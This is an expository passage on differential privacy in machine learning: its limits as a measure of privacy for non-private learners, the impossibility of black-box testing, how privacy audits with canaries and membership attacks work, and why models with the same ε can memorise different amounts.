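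Private learning with a small δ is possible only when the Littlestone dimension is finite, as Alon and colleagues proved, and later work proved that a finite dimension is enough. The same condition determines whether online learning is possible, where a learner predicts labels one at a time and must make only a limited number of mistakes. To learn a threshold on 64-bit numbers, an online learner can predict the label given by at least half of the thresholds not yet ruled out. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so the learner makes at most 64 mistakes. On a continuous line, the number of mistakes has no limit. *Do you pay for Privacy in Online learning?* (2022) reports that the first proof that a finite dimension is enough for private learning used a learner whose number of records is doubly exponential in the dimension, though later learners need far fewer.

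For some tasks, privacy never makes learning impossible. According to *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* (2026), every class of probability distributions that can be learned from samples can also be learned privately.

### Why rare cases are expensive

Even when a problem can be learned privately, doing so can reduce accuracy if the data have a long tail, meaning that they include many kinds of cases that are each very rare. Vitaly Feldman has argued that a learner may have to memorise the labels of individual records in such data to come close to the best possible accuracy.

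Suppose half of a hospital's patients have common conditions, and the other half are spread evenly over 100,000 rare ones. Each rare condition then affects 1 patient in 200,000. In a dataset of 100,000 records, about 30,000 of the rare conditions appear exactly once, and about 15% of future patients will have one of these conditions. For each condition, one of two treatments works, and records of other conditions don't help predict which.

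A learner that memorises the single example of each of these conditions will recommend the right treatment to all of those future patients. A private learner cannot rely on a single example. Replacing Jane's record with one in which the other treatment worked gives a neighbouring dataset, so the argument that limits a membership attack also limits the learner. With δ = 0, a private learner's chance of recommending the right treatment for Jane's condition, averaged over the two possibilities, is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 73.1% at ε = 1. Errors on these conditions lower accuracy across all patients by at least 7 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 4 at ε = 1.

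More data helps only with conditions that then appear several times. If the tail of rare conditions is long enough, a larger dataset also brings in new conditions that appear only once. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* points out that differential privacy limits what a model can learn about patients for whom there are very few examples. The loss of accuracy therefore falls mainly on people with rare conditions, whose records would also be the easiest to detect in a model trained without differential privacy.

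## Does differential privacy give a number to a learner that was not built to be private?

A hospital that trained a model without clipping or added noise may want to know how private its learner is. Aubinais and colleagues argue that differential privacy "does not provide a way of measuring the privacy" of an arbitrary learner like this one. They describe it as a tool for inducing privacy, because a designer can use a private mechanism to make a learner private. To measure privacy, they propose membership inference security (MIS), a score based on the best possible membership attack.

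The definition of differential privacy does not depend on how a learner was built, so every learner has a privacy profile, which gives the smallest δ for each ε. The claim that differential privacy does not measure the privacy of an arbitrary learner is therefore too strong if taken literally. The profile can even be informative for a procedure older than the definition, such as randomised response, which social scientists used for decades before 2006 and whose ε is exactly ln 3.

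For many ordinary learners, however, the profile contains very little information.

### Deterministic learners

The profile of a deterministic learner has only two possible shapes. If the learner returns the same model for every dataset, δ is 0 for every ε, and the learner is perfectly private. If its output ever changes, δ is 1 for every ε. The first section showed this for two neighbouring datasets that give different models. Such a pair exists whenever two datasets of the same size give different models, because replacing the records of one with those of the other, one at a time, must change the model at some step.

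Aubinais and colleagues state this result, their Lemma 33, for all deterministic learners. But their proof covers only the case in which two neighbouring datasets give different outputs, so the lemma needs an exception for constant learners, which give the same output on every pair of neighbours. Which learners are constant in this sense depends on how neighbours are defined. A learner that outputs only the number of records is constant if neighbours differ by replacing a record, but not if they differ by adding or removing one.

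For a deterministic learner, the profile therefore shows only whether the output depends on the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores a copy of its training data, has δ = 1 for every ε. So does a program that reports how much disk space a dataset takes up, rounded to the nearest terabyte. Amin and colleagues use the disk-space example to show what happens when a company tries to track the privacy loss of all its systems. In any large company, some program will almost certainly publish a deterministic function of user data, and strict accounting then means "uselessly concluding that the system has infinite privacy loss". If the company leaves such programs out of the accounts, it needs another rule for deciding which releases are safe, and differential privacy was meant to supply that rule.

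Many developers fix the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the random choices in training a neural network, so that they can repeat a run exactly. Training is then deterministic, and δ is 1 for every ε. With a fresh, secret seed, δ may be lower, but after thousands of steps the composition theorems only give an upper bound close to 1.

Aubinais and colleagues note that membership attacks can fail against a deterministic learner. They also state that, for any learner, the best attack becomes no better than guessing as the dataset grows. But the theorems behind this claim assume discrete data, such as combinations of age group, sex and postcode. With continuous data, such as precise measurements, a learner that copies its training records exposes all of them, however many there are.

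### What the attacker already knows

Some learners become safer with more data even when the data are continuous. Suppose a learner publishes the exact average of n numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The learner is deterministic and its output depends on the data, so δ is 1 for every ε. How much the average reveals about Jane Smith's number depends on what the attacker already knows.

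An attacker who knows the average and the other n − 1 numbers can recover Jane's exactly. For example, if the average of 10,000 numbers is 0.0123, their total is 123. If the other 9,999 add up to 121.6, Jane's is 1.4.

Now consider an attacker who knows only the distribution and wants to find out whether Jane's number, z, is in the data. Suppose it is equally likely to be in or out:

1. Without her number, the average varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n.
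2. With her number, it varies around z/n, with almost the same standard deviation.
3. The two centres are |z|/√n standard deviations apart.
4. The best attack is to guess "member" when the average is closer to z/n than to 0. Its true positive rate minus its false positive rate is 2Φ(|z|/(2√n)) − 1, or about 0.40|z|/√n.
5. The average value of |z| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the average difference between the two rates is 1/(π√n) ≈ 0.32/√n.

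For n = 10,000 the difference is 0.0032, so the chance of a correct guess is one half plus half of this difference, or 50.16%.

Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, prove a similar result for records with many independent features, when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of records. They measure how many standard deviations each of Jane's features is from the population average and combine these distances into one Euclidean length, which replaces |z| in the formula. Unusual records therefore leak more, as do records with more features. With 5,000 features and 1,000 people, the sizes used in their simulations, an attacker who knows only the distribution and Jane's record can guess her membership correctly about 87% of the time.

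| Data behind the exact average | Other records the attacker knows | Best balanced guess | δ at every ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, one number each | None | 50.2% | 1 |
| 10,000 people, one number each | 9,900 | 51.6% | 1 |
| 10,000 people, one number each | All 9,999 | 100% | 1 |
| 1,000 people, 5,000 numbers each | None | 87% | 1 |

Differential privacy gives the same result in all four cases. That result is accurate for an attacker who knows everyone else's number, but far too pessimistic for one who knows only the distribution.

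Several researchers have changed the definition to account for what the attacker does not know. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, by Bassily, Groce and colleagues (2013), gives the example of Facebook publishing the exact average income of its users. This violates differential privacy but seems harmless, because learning one user's income would require unrealistically precise knowledge about millions of others. They wanted, among other things, to analyse methods that were not designed to meet a privacy definition. Under their definition, the randomness of other people's data can help to hide a record. They prove that an exact sum satisfies it for any ε above zero, with a δ that shrinks exponentially as the number of records unknown to the attacker grows. The proof assumes, among other things, that the records are independent and lie within a bounded range.

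*Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) gives a similar example about a referendum. Suppose an attacker knows 99% of 10 million votes. If each of the other 100,000 votes is equally likely to be a "yes" or a "no", the number of "yes" votes among them has a standard deviation of 158. Jane's vote changes the total by at most 1, so an attacker who sees the exact result can guess how she voted with only 50.1% accuracy.

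Unlike the original definition, these results require an assumption about the attacker. They measure the privacy of a learner paired with a particular data distribution.

### One trained model

Nobody can determine a learner's privacy level, or even narrow it down, from the weights it produces, because a private learner and a non-private one can produce the same weights. For example, a learner that returns the same fixed weights 99% of the time and runs an ordinary regression the other 1% has δ = 0.01 at every ε. Changing the 1% can give any δ between 0 and 1, and all of these learners can publish the same model.

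Fixing both the model and its training data and asking how well the best possible attack would do does not work either, as Aubinais and colleagues explain. One possible attack contains a list of the training records and checks whether a given record is on it. If no new record exactly matches a training record, this attack is always right. It does not use the model, so it works just as well against the constant learner. Counting only the share of members that an attack detects does not help, because an attack that always answers "member" detects all of them.

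To avoid this problem, a measure has to leave something uncertain. In differential privacy, the attacker may know both candidate datasets but not which one the learner used or what random choices it made. In the framework of Aubinais and colleagues, the training data are random too. An experimenter who controls the training data can create similar uncertainty by including some records at random, then attack the trained model to gather evidence about the learner.

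### A proved ε and the true ε

A learner designed to be private usually comes with a published ε, which is a proven upper bound on the true ε rather than a measurement of it. For a given δ, the true ε is the smallest value for which the condition holds. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes several ways the bound can be loose, one of which is the accounting method. In the run that Abadi and colleagues analysed, two accounting methods gave bounds of 9.34 and 1.26 for the same training procedure, and both were correct.

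Another reason is that the analysis of DP-SGD assumes an observer who sees every training step, although developers usually release only the final model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), researchers do not know how to prove the guarantee without this assumption.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. At each step, a learner halves its weights, adds a gradient to which Jane's record contributes at most 1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the gradients do not depend on the current weights, so that we can do an exact calculation.

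An observer who sees the weights after each of 100 steps can work out every noisy gradient. For this observer, μ is 1 and ε is 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, as in the earlier example with 100 Gaussian steps. In the final weights, repeated halving has shrunk the contributions from earlier steps. Jane's record can move those weights by at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The variance of the noise is 100 · (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 133, so its standard deviation is 11.5. For someone who sees only the final model, μ is 2/11.5 = 0.17, and ε is about 0.62 at the same δ.

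After 10,000 steps, ε would be about 92 for the observer who sees every step, but still 0.62 for someone who sees only the final model. Both figures are exact. If nobody saw the earlier versions of the model, a developer who published 92 would greatly overstate the privacy loss.

In a neural network the gradients do depend on the weights, and no such simple formula exists. Experiments suggest that much of the gap between the proved ε and the measured leakage comes from what the attacker can see and from the data. *Beyond Membership* (2025) reports that Jayaraman and Evans found a large gap in 2019 when they attacked models trained with DP-SGD. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues tried progressively stronger attackers. With the strongest attacker and a worst-case dataset, the measured leakage came close to the proved bound. The bound was therefore nearly exact for the worst case it covered, but not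 for a typical dataset and an attacker who sees only the final model.

The true ε can also be higher than the published one, because the bound holds only if the software does what the proof assumes. Shuffled batches break that assumption, and Yuan (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found other mismatches. Yuan tested implementations of four DP-SGD algorithms, including the one in Meta's Opacus library, and measured more leakage than the standard analysis allows.

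An ordinary learner has no proved bound to start from. Xiao and Devadas (2023), in *PAC Privacy*, note that calculating a procedure's sensitivity is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every procedure. They propose a different definition of privacy, under which simulations can measure how hard it is to infer the data from a procedure's output.

### Why the worst case is deliberate

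Aubinais and colleagues object that differential privacy gives natural and pathological datasets the same importance. Their score averages over datasets drawn from a population, so pathological ones barely affect it. Defenders of differential privacy consider its focus on the worst case a strength, and Steinke and Ullman explain why in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* (2020).

One reason to consider the worst case is that doing so protects unusual people. Suppose someone calculates the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who have tested positive for COVID-19, and it is more than a billion dollars. Anyone can then guess that Jeff Bezos is one of them, knowing nothing about the other 99 except roughly how much people normally own.

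The average of 10,000 normal values has the same weakness. The 50.2% figure is an average over people whose numbers come from the assumed distribution. If Jane's number is 500, perhaps because of a rare condition or a data entry error, it moves the average of the values by 0.05, which is five times that average's standard deviation. An attacker who knows her number can guess her membership correctly 99.4% of the time.

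Small errors in an assumption can also matter. Steinke and Ullman imagine measurements from two test centres, one that rounds to whole numbers and one that keeps two decimal places. The difference hardly affects an analyst's estimate of the average. But if all 100 people in a dataset went to the centre that rounds, the exact average has at most two decimal places, so an average of 7.1234 reveals that someone went to the other centre.

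Steinke and Ullman mainly argue that assumptions about the data are also assumptions about what the attacker knows. Even a correct description of the data may not describe the attacker's beliefs. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people, each with 100,000 features and one secret answer. All of these values are independent fair coin tosses, coded as +1 or −1. An analyst chooses a weight for each feature. The data holder multiplies every person's features by their weights and by that person's secret answer, then publishes the sum of all the results.

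If every weight is +1 or −1 and the weights are chosen independently of the data, replacing one record typically changes this sum by a few hundred. Noise of that size does not protect Jane from an attacker who knows her features and uses them as the weights. Her record then contributes +100,000 or −100,000, depending on her secret answer, while the other 999 people contribute a random total of about 10,000 in either direction. The sign of the published sum almost certainly reveals her answer. Noise scaled to the worst case, in the hundreds of thousands, would have hidden it.

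An attacker may also gain the missing knowledge later. An attacker who sees the exact average before and after Jane withdraws her record can work out her number. Steinke and Ullman warn that average-case definitions lack the strong composition properties of differential privacy. Bassily and colleagues, for example, prove a composition theorem for their definition only when each of two results remains private against an attacker who has information from the other.

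Steinke and Ullman recommend using assumptions about the data to predict how accurate an answer will be, and leaving them out of the privacy guarantee. If such an assumption is wrong, the guarantee still holds. The answer may be inaccurate, but the hospital can correct it later, whereas it could not take back a disclosure.

### How much of the claim holds

These arguments support the worst case as a standard for a promise made in advance, but they do not make δ = 1 a useful measurement of an exact average. The claim of Aubinais and colleagues is therefore partly right, but it is overstated if it means that differential privacy can measure only learners designed to be private. Clipping, added noise and privacy accounting are ways to make a learner private, but the definition applies to any learner and can give a useful number for one not designed for privacy.

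Suppose a statistician picks a classifier at random from a finite list, with probability proportional to e^(−0.05 · errors), to reflect uncertainty about which one is best. This is the private learner that Kasiviswanathan and colleagues described, with ε = 0.1, so it is differentially private even though the statistician did not design it for privacy.

The definition of differential privacy assigns every learner a privacy profile but gives no general method for finding it. The profile of a deterministic learner is easy to find, but a harmless average has the same profile as a copy of the training data. If a hospital learns that its regression has δ = 1, it knows that some attacker could detect some record in some dataset, but not whether any realistic attacker could detect one of its patients.

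Aubinais and colleagues prove that a small ε guarantees a high MIS for any learner and any population. But a learner can have a high MIS without a small ε. The exact average of 10,000 normal values, for example, has an MIS of about 0.997 but no finite ε.

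## Can the privacy parameter of a black-box learner be tested or estimated?

A tester can try to estimate a learner's privacy profile by training many models on one dataset and many on a neighbouring one, then comparing how often each kind of model comes out. The tester has black-box access if they can choose the data and see the resulting models but cannot look inside the learner.

Black-box experiments can show that a learner is less private than claimed, but in general they cannot confirm the claim, however many models the tester trains.

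### Rare outputs

*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves that, for pure differential privacy, no test with a limited number of runs can reliably check a claimed ε. A reliable test would give the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time, accepting every learner that meets the claimed ε and rejecting every learner whose true ε is higher by more than some margin.

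Their proof compares two learners that each have a common output and a very rare one. The table shows an example with a claimed ε of 1.

| | Probability of the rare output with Jane Smith's record | Probability without it | True ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private learner | e⁻²¹ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | e⁻²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Non-private learner | e⁻²¹ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | e⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 19 |

If a tester runs either learner a million times on each dataset, the chance of seeing the rare output even once is below 0.3%. The tester almost always sees only the common output and cannot tell the learners apart. More runs would settle this case, but the same problem would arise with a learner whose rare output is even rarer.

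Estimating ε is no easier. In *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) proved that no estimator has guaranteed precision, even one that uses the results so far to decide when to stop. For any estimator, there is some learner for which its estimate of ε is off by more than 10 at least 99% of the time. Piantanida co-wrote both this paper and the one by Aubinais and colleagues, and the result supports the latter's view that differential privacy gives no way to measure the privacy of an arbitrary learner.

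The privacy parameter ε can be estimated if the output is a number in a fixed range and its probability density is smooth enough. Smoothness guarantees every part of the range some minimum probability, so a large privacy loss cannot occur only in outputs too rare to observe. Gorla and colleagues divide the range into small intervals, count how often the outputs land in each, and take the largest ratio between the counts for different inputs. Their smoothness condition is strict. For Laplace noise confined to the range from 0 to 1, it holds at ε = 1 but fails at ε = 1.25. They also point out that a company could get the estimator to confirm a false ε by lying about how smooth its mechanism is.

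### Outputs that hide a message

A small δ allows a test to ignore very rare outputs, so (ε, δ)-differential privacy can be tested with a finite number of runs. Suppose the test must detect a violation only when the true δ exceeds the claimed one by more than α. Gilbert and McMillan's test needs a number of runs proportional to N/α² on each dataset, where N is the number of possible outputs. They also proved that any test needs at least about 1/α² runs, and that the number must grow almost in proportion to N.

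Neither requirement is realistic for model training. A tester would need about 10¹⁶ runs to detect an excess δ of 10⁻⁸, and a model with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible outputs.

An example shows why the number of possible outputs matters. Suppose a learner attaches a twelve-digit serial number to every model. A harmless learner picks the number at random from all 10¹². A leaky learner uses a secret list that splits the numbers into two random halves, and picks from one half if Jane's record is in the data and from the other if it is not. Anyone who has the list can tell from the serial number whether her record was used, so δ is 1 at every ε. A tester who trains 1,000 models with Jane's record and 1,000 without it will almost certainly see 2,000 different numbers from either learner.

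Shi and Ma (2025) proved in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* that for any test that wrongly rejects private learners at most 5% of the time, some clearly non-private learner passes at least 95% of the time. They also gave a test that keeps the rate of false rejections below any chosen level, with no assumptions about the learner. A rejection can therefore be trusted, but a pass doesn't show that the learner is private.

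### Why verifying is as hard as breaking

Gilbert and McMillan also showed that a test able to verify a privacy guarantee would double as an attack. Suppose a test needs r runs on each dataset. Take any learner that it should reject, and two neighbouring datasets D and D′ on which that learner breaks its claim. An attacker who knows how the learner works, and sees r models all trained on one of these datasets, can find out which one it was:

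1. The attacker runs the learner r times on D to get a second batch of models.
2. The attacker gives both batches to the test, as if they came from two neighbouring datasets.
3. If the original models came from D, the two batches have the same distribution. A learner that treats both datasets identically is perfectly private, so the test accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
4. If the original models came from D′, the batches show the violation, and the test rejects with a probability of at least 2/3.

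A strong guarantee is supposed to make this attack fail unless the attacker sees many runs, so testing such a guarantee also takes many runs. For example, someone who sees repeated randomised responses with ε = 0.1 needs about 74 of them to tell a true "yes" from a true "no" correctly two-thirds of the time. Any test that distinguishes a true ε of 0.1 from a claimed 0.05 therefore needs at least 74 runs on each dataset, and distinguishing 0.01 from 0.005 takes about 7,400. These limits apply even to a tester who has a full description of the learner but cannot be sure it is accurate.

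These figures are for one pair of neighbouring datasets, but differential privacy must hold for every pair. A tester can check randomly chosen pairs, but only for a weaker guarantee that allows violations on a small share of pairs. This requires knowing the distribution of the data and, if that share is one in a thousand, thousands of times as many runs as testing a single pair.

### How an audit works

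A privacy audit looks for evidence against a claimed ε without trying to confirm it. The first section showed that an attack on an (ε, δ)-differentially private learner has a true positive rate of at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. An attack that does better disproves the claim. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, turned this into a method for auditing trained models:

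1. Choose a dataset and a canary, which is a record made to be easy to detect, such as an image with the wrong label.
2. Train 1,000 models on the dataset without the canary and 1,000 with it, using fresh random numbers each time.
3. Score each model by how well it fits the canary, and guess "member" if the score is above a threshold.
4. Count the correct and false "member" guesses.
5. Work out the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate that are consistent with these counts.
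6. Calculate the lower bound ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate) for ε.

Step 5 is needed because the attack may have been lucky. Suppose it guesses "member" in 300 of 1,000 runs with the canary and in 50 of 1,000 runs without it. The observed true and false positive rates, 30% and 5%, would give ε = ln 6 ≈ 1.8. Auditors usually allow for luck with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use exact binomial probabilities. Here, with 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 27.2% and the false positive rate at most 6.5%, so the lower bound on ε is about 1.4.

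If the auditor repeated the whole experiment many times, at most 5% of the lower bounds would be higher than the true ε.

### A perfect attack on a deterministic learner

Now suppose the learner is deterministic, such as the regularised regression from the section on stability. It produces one set of weights with the canary and a different set without it. An attack that checks the weights is right in all 2,000 runs, and the learner has no finite ε.

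The audit cannot show this. If the true false positive rate were p, the chance of seeing no false positives in 1,000 runs would be (1 − p)^1000. This is 2.5% when p is 0.37%, so the auditor can rule out only rates above 0.37%. By the same calculation, the true positive rate is at least 99.63%. The 95% lower bound is

ln(0.9963 / 0.0037) ≈ 5.6.

The 5.6 figure depends only on the number of runs and the confidence level. A learner that used randomised response with ε = 9 to reveal whether the canary was present would have a 78% chance of producing the same perfect score.

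| Runs on each side | Highest possible lower bound on ε (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

An auditor who wants to disprove a claim of ε = 8 needs at least 11,000 runs on each of the two neighboring datasets, even with a perfect attack. Jagielski and colleagues describe the same limit, noting that with 500 runs at 99% confidence, no audit can report an ε above 4.54. They sometimes planted k copies of a canary to make it easier to detect. By the group rule, the auditor must then divide the result by k, which also lowers the largest ε the audit can report.

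A tester who knows that the learner is deterministic needs to run it only once on each of two neighboring datasets, because if the two models differ, δ is 1 at every ε. But a black-box tester cannot be sure that the learner is deterministic, because even after a thousand runs produce identical models, the next run could produce a different one.

### Weak attacks

An audit can also give a low figure for ε because the attack is weak. Jagielski and colleagues audited training with clipped gradients but no noise, which has no finite ε, on small images of clothing. A standard attack that adds marked images to the training data gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11.

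Clipping limits how far a planted record can push the weights, so Jagielski and colleagues designed records that push in the direction in which the weights normally vary least, where a small push is easier to detect. Against DP-SGD, these records gave lower bounds on ε about ten times higher than those from earlier attacks, and within a factor of about ten of the proved ε.

Later attacks came closer to the proved ε. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose the starting weights that make a canary easiest to detect. They looked only at the final models and reported an ε of 7.21 for a handwritten-digit classifier with a proved ε of 10.

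The strength of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the population. Many attacks use other records from the same population, called reference records, to learn what score to expect from a non-member. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, asked how many reference records an attacker needs. They studied a learner that adds noise to the average of n records, each with many features, and publishes the result. The noise has the same pattern of correlations as the population, and ρ is its size relative to the variation between records.

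Researchers have proved that an attacker may need a number of reference records proportional to n + n²ρ², where n is the number of training records, to do even slightly better than guessing, even in cases where an attacker who knew the population exactly would succeed. For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives about a million records, 100 times the size of the training set. If the attacker already knows the correlations between the features, about 100 records are enough.

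Existing attacks use about as many reference records as there are training records, and use them only to set the threshold, so extra records would not help. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that audits based on these attacks may underestimate the leakage.

### Auditing in one training run

Training thousands of copies of a large language model would cost too much. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski avoid this by using many canaries in a single run. They toss a fair coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores all the canaries, guesses "in" for those with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

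All of the guesses concern the same model, so they are not independent, and the auditor cannot use Clopper–Pearson intervals. But if the learner is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, even someone who knows how every other coin fell can guess a particular coin correctly with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The auditor can therefore treat the guesses as if each were independently correct with that probability, and the resulting lower bound on ε is still valid.

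If 800 of 1,000 guesses are correct, the 95% lower bound on ε is about 1.25. If all 1,000 are correct, it is 5.8. The number of guesses therefore limits the bound a one-run audit can give, much as the number of runs does in the original kind of audit.

Developers can also audit a model they have already trained by comparing its training records with held-out records. But if the two groups differ, perhaps because the held-out patients arrived later, an attack may be able to tell them apart without using the model.

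### Using knowledge of the mechanism

Early one-run audits gave estimates well below the true ε, even for a Gaussian mechanism, whose ε is known exactly. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* that neither the original method nor an improved one by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri came close. The gap arises because much of the mechanism's ε comes from rare outputs that reveal far more than most. With μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a Gaussian mechanism has an ε of 4.38, but the best attack guesses a coin toss correctly only 69% of the time, which converts directly to an ε of just 0.81.

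An auditor who knows that the noise is Gaussian can estimate μ from the error rates and then calculate ε. Suppose an attack on this mechanism makes 308 errors in 1,000 runs on each side. The direct formula gives a lower bound of 0.67 on ε, while the Gaussian method gives about 3.6. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) introduced this kind of audit for DP-SGD. Xiang and colleagues use similar knowledge in a single run, and also account for the auditor guessing only about the canaries with the most extreme scores.

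Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, estimate ε without using guesses. They trained an image classifier with DP-SGD and planted 5,000 canaries, each with an artificial gradient that affects a single weight. The auditor adds up the noisy gradients for that weight from every training step. Because each total combines thousands of noisy values, it is very close to normally distributed, whether or not the canary was in the data. The auditor fits one normal curve to the totals for the included canaries and another to the totals for the omitted ones, allows for sampling error, and calculates ε from the two curves.

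Agrawal and colleagues also planted three common mistakes in the training code, each of which makes the true ε higher than the claimed value of 8. A lower bound on ε above 8 shows that the code contains a mistake.

| Training code (claimed ε = 8) | True ε | Agrawal and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
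| Noise set for half the real clipping threshold | 22.0 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Twice as many steps as the accountant assumed | 12.1 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Twice the sampling rate the accountant assumed | 18.9 | 16.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 |

This method needs access to every noisy gradient and assumes that the totals are normally distributed. The assumption is reasonable for DP-SGD, even when the code contains mistakes like these, because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise at every step. An auditor has no such reason to expect normal distributions from an ordinary learner. One-run audits that use only the final model are weaker. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) tries to improve them with a stronger attack.

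### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

Every audit that turns scores into guesses needs a threshold. Many auditors calculate a lower bound on ε for each threshold and report the highest. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true ε, but the highest one can have a greater chance, because picking it favours bounds that are high by luck.

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect by simulating audits of a Gaussian mechanism whose true μ was 2. With 1,000 scores on each side, 8.9% of the reported lower bounds exceeded the true value. With 10,000, the share rose to 19.4%, almost four times the 5% that the stated confidence allows.

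They describe several valid ways to choose a threshold. The table shows the highest lower bound that each could give in the earlier example of a perfect attack with 1,000 runs on each side.

| How the auditor chooses the threshold | Highest possible lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| Fixes it before seeing any scores | 5.6 |
| Chooses it on one-fifth of the runs and tests it on the rest, doing this for each fifth in turn | 5.0 |
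| Takes the best of 100 thresholds listed in advance, with a stricter confidence level for each | 4.8 |
| Takes the best of all thresholds, using an error margin that covers every one at once | 3.1 |

Dorseuil and colleagues then recalculated the lower bounds from earlier audits of real models. For audits that had picked the best threshold after seeing the results, valid methods gave lower bounds 5% to 93% smaller. The largest drop was in an experiment from *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* with a proved ε of 1, where the bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04. At a proved ε of 16, it fell from 14.1 to 12.0. For Annamalai and De Cristofaro's method, the bound fell by 74% at a proved ε of 1 and by 12% at 10. Jagielski and colleagues had chosen their thresholds on separate runs, so their bounds were valid, and a more efficient method raised them by up to 40%.

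Some of the drop occurs because the valid methods are conservative. In the simulations, their lower bounds exceeded the true ε less than 0.5% of the time, when 5% would have been acceptable. Nobody knows the true ε of the real models, so Dorseuil and colleagues could not measure how often the original audits had overstated it.

The correction still weakens the evidence that the proved ε of DP-SGD is nearly exact. For proved values of 4 and above, the lower bounds in the 2023 experiment fell from 78–88% of the proved ε to 46–75% with valid methods.

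### What an audit can establish

If an auditor's method is valid, a lower bound above the claimed ε is good evidence that the claim is false. The cause may be a mistake in the proof or in the code. Xiang and colleagues list mistakes found in practice, including a flawed analysis of the sparse vector technique (a standard building block), rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and badly managed random seeds.

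An audit can also show that an ordinary learner leaks, even if nobody has claimed it is private. If an attack on a hospital's learner gives a lower bound of 3 on the privacy parameter, the hospital knows that at least one record in at least one dataset is badly exposed, although that record may be an artificial canary unlike any real patient.

A low audit result does not support any conclusion about a learner's privacy because, as Kifer and colleagues note, a test can at best fail to find a violation. Having the source code is not enough in general either, because no program can decide for every piece of code whether it is differentially private. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* describes a version of DP-SGD that removes unusual-looking records during training. It has the same proved ε as before, but existing audits give an ε estimate close to 0. The new version may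 be more private, or the audits may be missing the leakage.

For a model trained with DP-SGD, an audit gives a lower limit on ε and the proof gives an upper limit. In the correct run that Agrawal and colleagues audited, the true ε lies between about 6.7 and 8. An ordinary learner has no proved upper limit, so if an audit gives a lower limit of 0.3, the true ε could be anything from 0.3 to infinity.

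## Do two learners with the same ε leak the same amount?

Two learners can have the same proved ε and leak very different amounts, because a proved ε is only an upper limit on leakage. For example, DP-SGD with a learning rate of zero never changes the weights, so the model reveals nothing about its training data. Its proved ε is still the same as for an ordinary run, because it depends only on the noise, the sampling and the number of steps.

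A model like this is useless. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked how much leakage varies among useful private models.

### Same ε, different memorisation

Hu and colleagues used DP-SGD to fine-tune existing language models, that is, to continue training them on new data. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2 on about 33,500 emails by employees of Enron, a former energy company. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2, a newer and larger model, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors.

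The researchers aimed for ε values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. For each target, they varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, then chose the noise that met the target. They tried 23 combinations of settings for the smaller GPT-2, 15 for the larger one and 60 for Llama-2 in each experiment. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement on held-out text.

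To measure memorisation, the researchers picked secrets that a model fine-tuned without privacy had memorised. The Enron secrets were 13 strings, such as an email signature with phone numbers. For each string, they searched for the shortest prompt that made the model produce it, and divided the string's length by the prompt's length. A high ratio means the weights store much of the string. They also gave the model the start of a string and checked whether it produced the rest. The TOFU secrets were the genres of 52 authors, and the score was the share of authors whose genre the model named when asked. Llama-2 scored 0.135 before fine-tuning.

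At ε = 8, some Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights scored above 0.8, while others had learned little about the authors' genres. These models had trained on a version of TOFU that added three paraphrases of each record. The spread in scores grew with ε, model size, dataset size, and the number of times a secret appeared. Changing the random seed mattered much less than changing the settings.

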